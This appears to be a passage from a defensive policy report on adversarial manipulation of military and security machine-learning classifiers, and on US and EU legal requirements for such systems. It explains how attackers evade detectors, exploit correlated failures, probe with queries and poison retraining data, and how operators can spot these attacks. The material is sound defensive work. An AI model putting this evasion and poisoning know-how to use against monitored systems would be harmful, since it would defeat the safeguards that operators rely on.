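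Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a continuous record of each object and match every new detection to it, whatever the current label. A monitoring receiver could do the same for transmitters, recording each one's frequency, direction and past labels. If the label of a transmitter on the watch list suddenly changes to "routine" while its frequency and direction stay the same, the receiver should alert an analyst.

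The Uber accident, which involved no attack, shows that different sensors can fail together by chance, but not how hard it would be for an opponent to cause this. The RAND study didn't test an attack on combined sensors, so its recommendation is based on reasoning and this one case.

#### Two detectors with a shared weakness

Suppose a system raises an alarm if either of two detectors does. It misses an attack only when both miss it:

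P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Each detector normally misses 10% of attacks. An opponent then finds a manipulation that makes the first one miss 90%.

| Situation | First misses | Second misses, of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, independent errors | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Manipulation affects only the first | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Manipulation usually transfers to the second | 90% | 80% | 72% |

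If each detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, the pair has a rate of up to 2%. The operator faces these extra false alarms in every row, but in the last row the second detector reduces missed attacks by only 18 percentage points. Requiring both detectors to agree would cut false alarms, but an opponent could then hide an attack by fooling just one. The buyer should measure how often the second detector misses what the first has missed when both are under attack, because errors that are independent on ordinary inputs may not be independent on manipulated ones.

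Two neural networks trained on the same recordings and taking input from the same antenna are likely to share weaknesses. A second receiver some distance away gives better protection against a separate attacker, but it helps less when the sender perturbs its own signal.

A conventional detector kept in parallel is most useful if it measures something the opponent can't avoid, such as the number of password guesses on the login server. A transmitter has to put energy into the band, so an energy detector will show that someone is transmitting even if the classifier gets the modulation wrong. An older classifier doesn't necessarily provide an independent check, since the perturbations of Hameed and colleagues also fooled a decision tree.

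### Limiting feedback and keeping secrets

An attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 50 days at 20 trial connections a day, though an intruder who sees only labels may need many more queries. If the operator allows only five connections a day from each computer, the same attack takes 200 days from one computer but only 20 days from ten. The limit should therefore apply to groups of similar connections as well as to each source. The operator can also delay some blocks and apply them in batches, so that the intruder can't easily tell which connection caused them. The delay gives a real attack more time, so it suits only connections that can do little immediate harm. These measures don't stop an opponent who has bought the same product from testing attacks on their own copy.

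Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to prioritize protecting model weights and training data. But secrecy gave little protection in their own experiment, and they say the defender should weigh its cost against its benefit. Encrypting stored weights and restricting access to training data are still cheap enough to be worth doing. A buyer shouldn't treat secret weights as a reason to accept a classifier, especially if the device will operate where an opponent could capture it.

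### Human review and abstention

In RAND's hypothetical system, people check only the AI's positive detections, so they catch false alarms but not missed targets. Reviewers therefore also need to see a random sample of the inputs that the system did not flag.

Suppose the monitoring receiver handles 10,000 transmissions a day, 20 of them on the watch list, and a manipulation makes the classifier label 18 of the 20 as routine. An analyst who examines 200 randomly chosen "routine" transmissions a day will come across a mislabelled one about every three days on average. If the analyst recognises mislabelled transmissions, the chance of finding at least one in a week is about 92%. With 20 samples a day, the chance falls to about 22%.

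A person should confirm any classifier output that could lead to an attack on somebody or cut off an important service. The reviewer needs the recording or captured traffic as well as the label and confidence score, because a fooled classifier can give a wrong label a high score.

When the classifier abstains, the system needs a default action, and the safest one depends on what the opponent wants. The monitoring receiver can save the recording and send it to an analyst. A radio that shares a band should fall back on an energy detector, because if it treated "unsure" as "busy", an opponent could silence it by causing abstentions. An intrusion detector can let a doubtful connection continue at a reduced speed while it keeps a copy. Each default also needs a limit. If the analyst can handle 200 abstentions a day and 2,000 arrive, the system should save them all, report a possible attack and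 put the most important frequencies first.

### Noticing manipulation without the right answers

In service, nobody tells the operator which labels were wrong. A change in the mix of labels is one possible sign of manipulation, but it can have other causes. If watch-listed transmissions fall from 20 a day to two, the opponent may have fooled the classifier or moved its unit away.

Disagreement between independent classifiers is more informative. Suppose two of them normally disagree on 1% of the 10,000 daily transmissions, or 100 a day. If a manipulation fools only one of them, the 18 hidden transmissions raise the count to 118, an increase that could easily be chance. Over a week, the total rises from about 700 to 826, nearly five standard deviations above normal. Real disagreement counts vary more than they would by chance alone, so the operator should set the alert level from several months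 of records.

The receiver can sometimes check a label against the signal itself. If the classifier labels a signal 16-QAM but the symbols cluster around two positions instead of sixteen, the label is probably wrong. The operator can also inject known test signals, including some with perturbations that the classifier withstood at acceptance. If the classifier starts to get these wrong, something has changed since acceptance. A rise in abstentions, or a series of similar inputs close to the alarm threshold, may mean somebody is probing the classifier.

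#### The comparison with electronic warfare

Zhang and colleagues compare this problem with the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar equipment. The outcome depended on how quickly a side recognised that a device no longer worked, withdrew it and issued a replacement. For AI, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, distributing software takes hours and training people takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is the hardest to predict.

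In the earlier network example, the operator took 37 days to notice that the detection rate had halved. If the fix takes another 14 days, the intruder has 51 days. Developing the fix in seven days shortens that to 44, but noticing the attack within seven days shortens it to 21. An operator in this position should spend money on monitoring before faster retraining.

The comparison may be too favourable to the defender. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a specific example is often trivial once the defender has found it. But in the password-guessing experiment, retraining helped only against the variants the researchers had added. An opponent who has the new weights can also compute another perturbation in seconds, much faster than a wartime engineer could build a new jammer. Replacing the model gains time only if the opponent needs a while to learn about the replacement.

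#### Retraining on the opponent's data

Retraining can make the damage permanent if the system uses its own labels as training data. In the network example, the detector labels 50 manipulated connections a day as benign. After 37 days, the training data contains 1,850 of these mislabelled connections, and the next model learns to classify such traffic as benign.

An opponent can also exploit retraining. If it sends decoys that resemble the defender's own radios, and the defender adds them to the training set as hostile, the new model may start flagging friendly transmissions.

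The operator can reduce both risks by holding new data back for a few weeks, limiting how much any one source contributes and having people check a sample of the labels. A fixed test set that never receives data from the field will show whether the new model has got worse at something the old one could do. The operator should also run both models on the same live traffic for a while, examine the cases where their outputs differ, and then keep the old version in case the new one fails. If an urgent repair doesn't leave time for all this, a temporary rule that sends suspicious inputs to an analyst is safer than hurried retraining.

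### What US law requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The listed threats include model tampering, model extraction and prompt injection. Evasion by altered inputs isn't listed, but the list is only illustrative and the general wording is broad enough to cover it. The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

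The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more to suppliers. It requires a security framework that protects weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a system. The framework must cover data poisoning, adversarial tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, in proportion to the risk. The department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow it. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the harm from slowing AI development.

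Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the framework itself has no deadline. Only a status update was due, also on 16 June. According to the law firm, the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began with the act for fiscal 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025. At that pace, contractors may not face binding rules under section 1513 until the early 2030s.

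The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date had passed and argued that the content of the framework matters more than the report. As of early December 2026, the policy, the status update and the August report don't appear to be public, so a buyer can't yet copy a pass mark from them. The law requires the two reports to go to congressional committees, not to the public, so the department may still have met its deadlines.

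The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other provisions. Section 1507 bars the department from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing unless it first sends Congress a certification. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a common assessment framework for AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the framework is due in June 2027 and that the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a signal classifier used by a few dozen specialists could fall outside the mandatory assessments even if its errors were serious.

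#### The incident-reporting proposal

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the US Department of Defense. The programme would cover incidents in development, testing and procurement as well as in operation, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, called it the first of its kind. MeriTalk reported that the full committee kept the proposal in the bill it approved. By October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the wider bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

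The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated text. It lists a pilot programme on automated data security tools for AI systems, and regional test hubs that might ease the shortage of test grounds. It was still a bill on that date, so the incident-reporting programme was not yet law. The House proposal was in Title XV, so a buyer should look there in the final act. The House's May draft also had its own sections 1512 and 1513, on different subjects, so a contract should cite the year.

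A buyer can require incident reports by contract without waiting for Congress. The contract could make the supplier report any confirmed manipulation within 72 hours, say which versions are affected, and provide the inputs that caused the error.

### What European law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names the attacks more directly than section 1512. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state accuracy levels in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model err. The Article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It sets no PSR, detection rate or other number, so a supplier and a buyer could disagree about what is "appropriate" unless their contract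 defines it.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many of the classifiers discussed here will remain outside the high-risk rules even then, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. If a company also sells a military modulation classifier to a civilian spectrum regulator, the exclusion doesn't cover that use, but Article 15 applies only if the system meets the Act's definition of high-risk.

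The high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of electricity, gas and water supply. Recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation and isn't a rule in itself, but this one is clear enough that a pure intrusion detector, even one that protects a power grid, will normally fall outside the category. A system that also shuts down equipment to protect people may fall within it. The EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act lists intrusion detection systems among its important products, but excludes products made only for defence.

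Telecom standards are more specific about who must do what. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires developers to test a system's security before release and operators to test it again before deployment. An auditor can check whether those tests took place, but the standard sets no minimum for how many attacks a modulation classifier must withstand. A buyer can cite the standard to require testing and add a requirement like the two above to set the pass mark.
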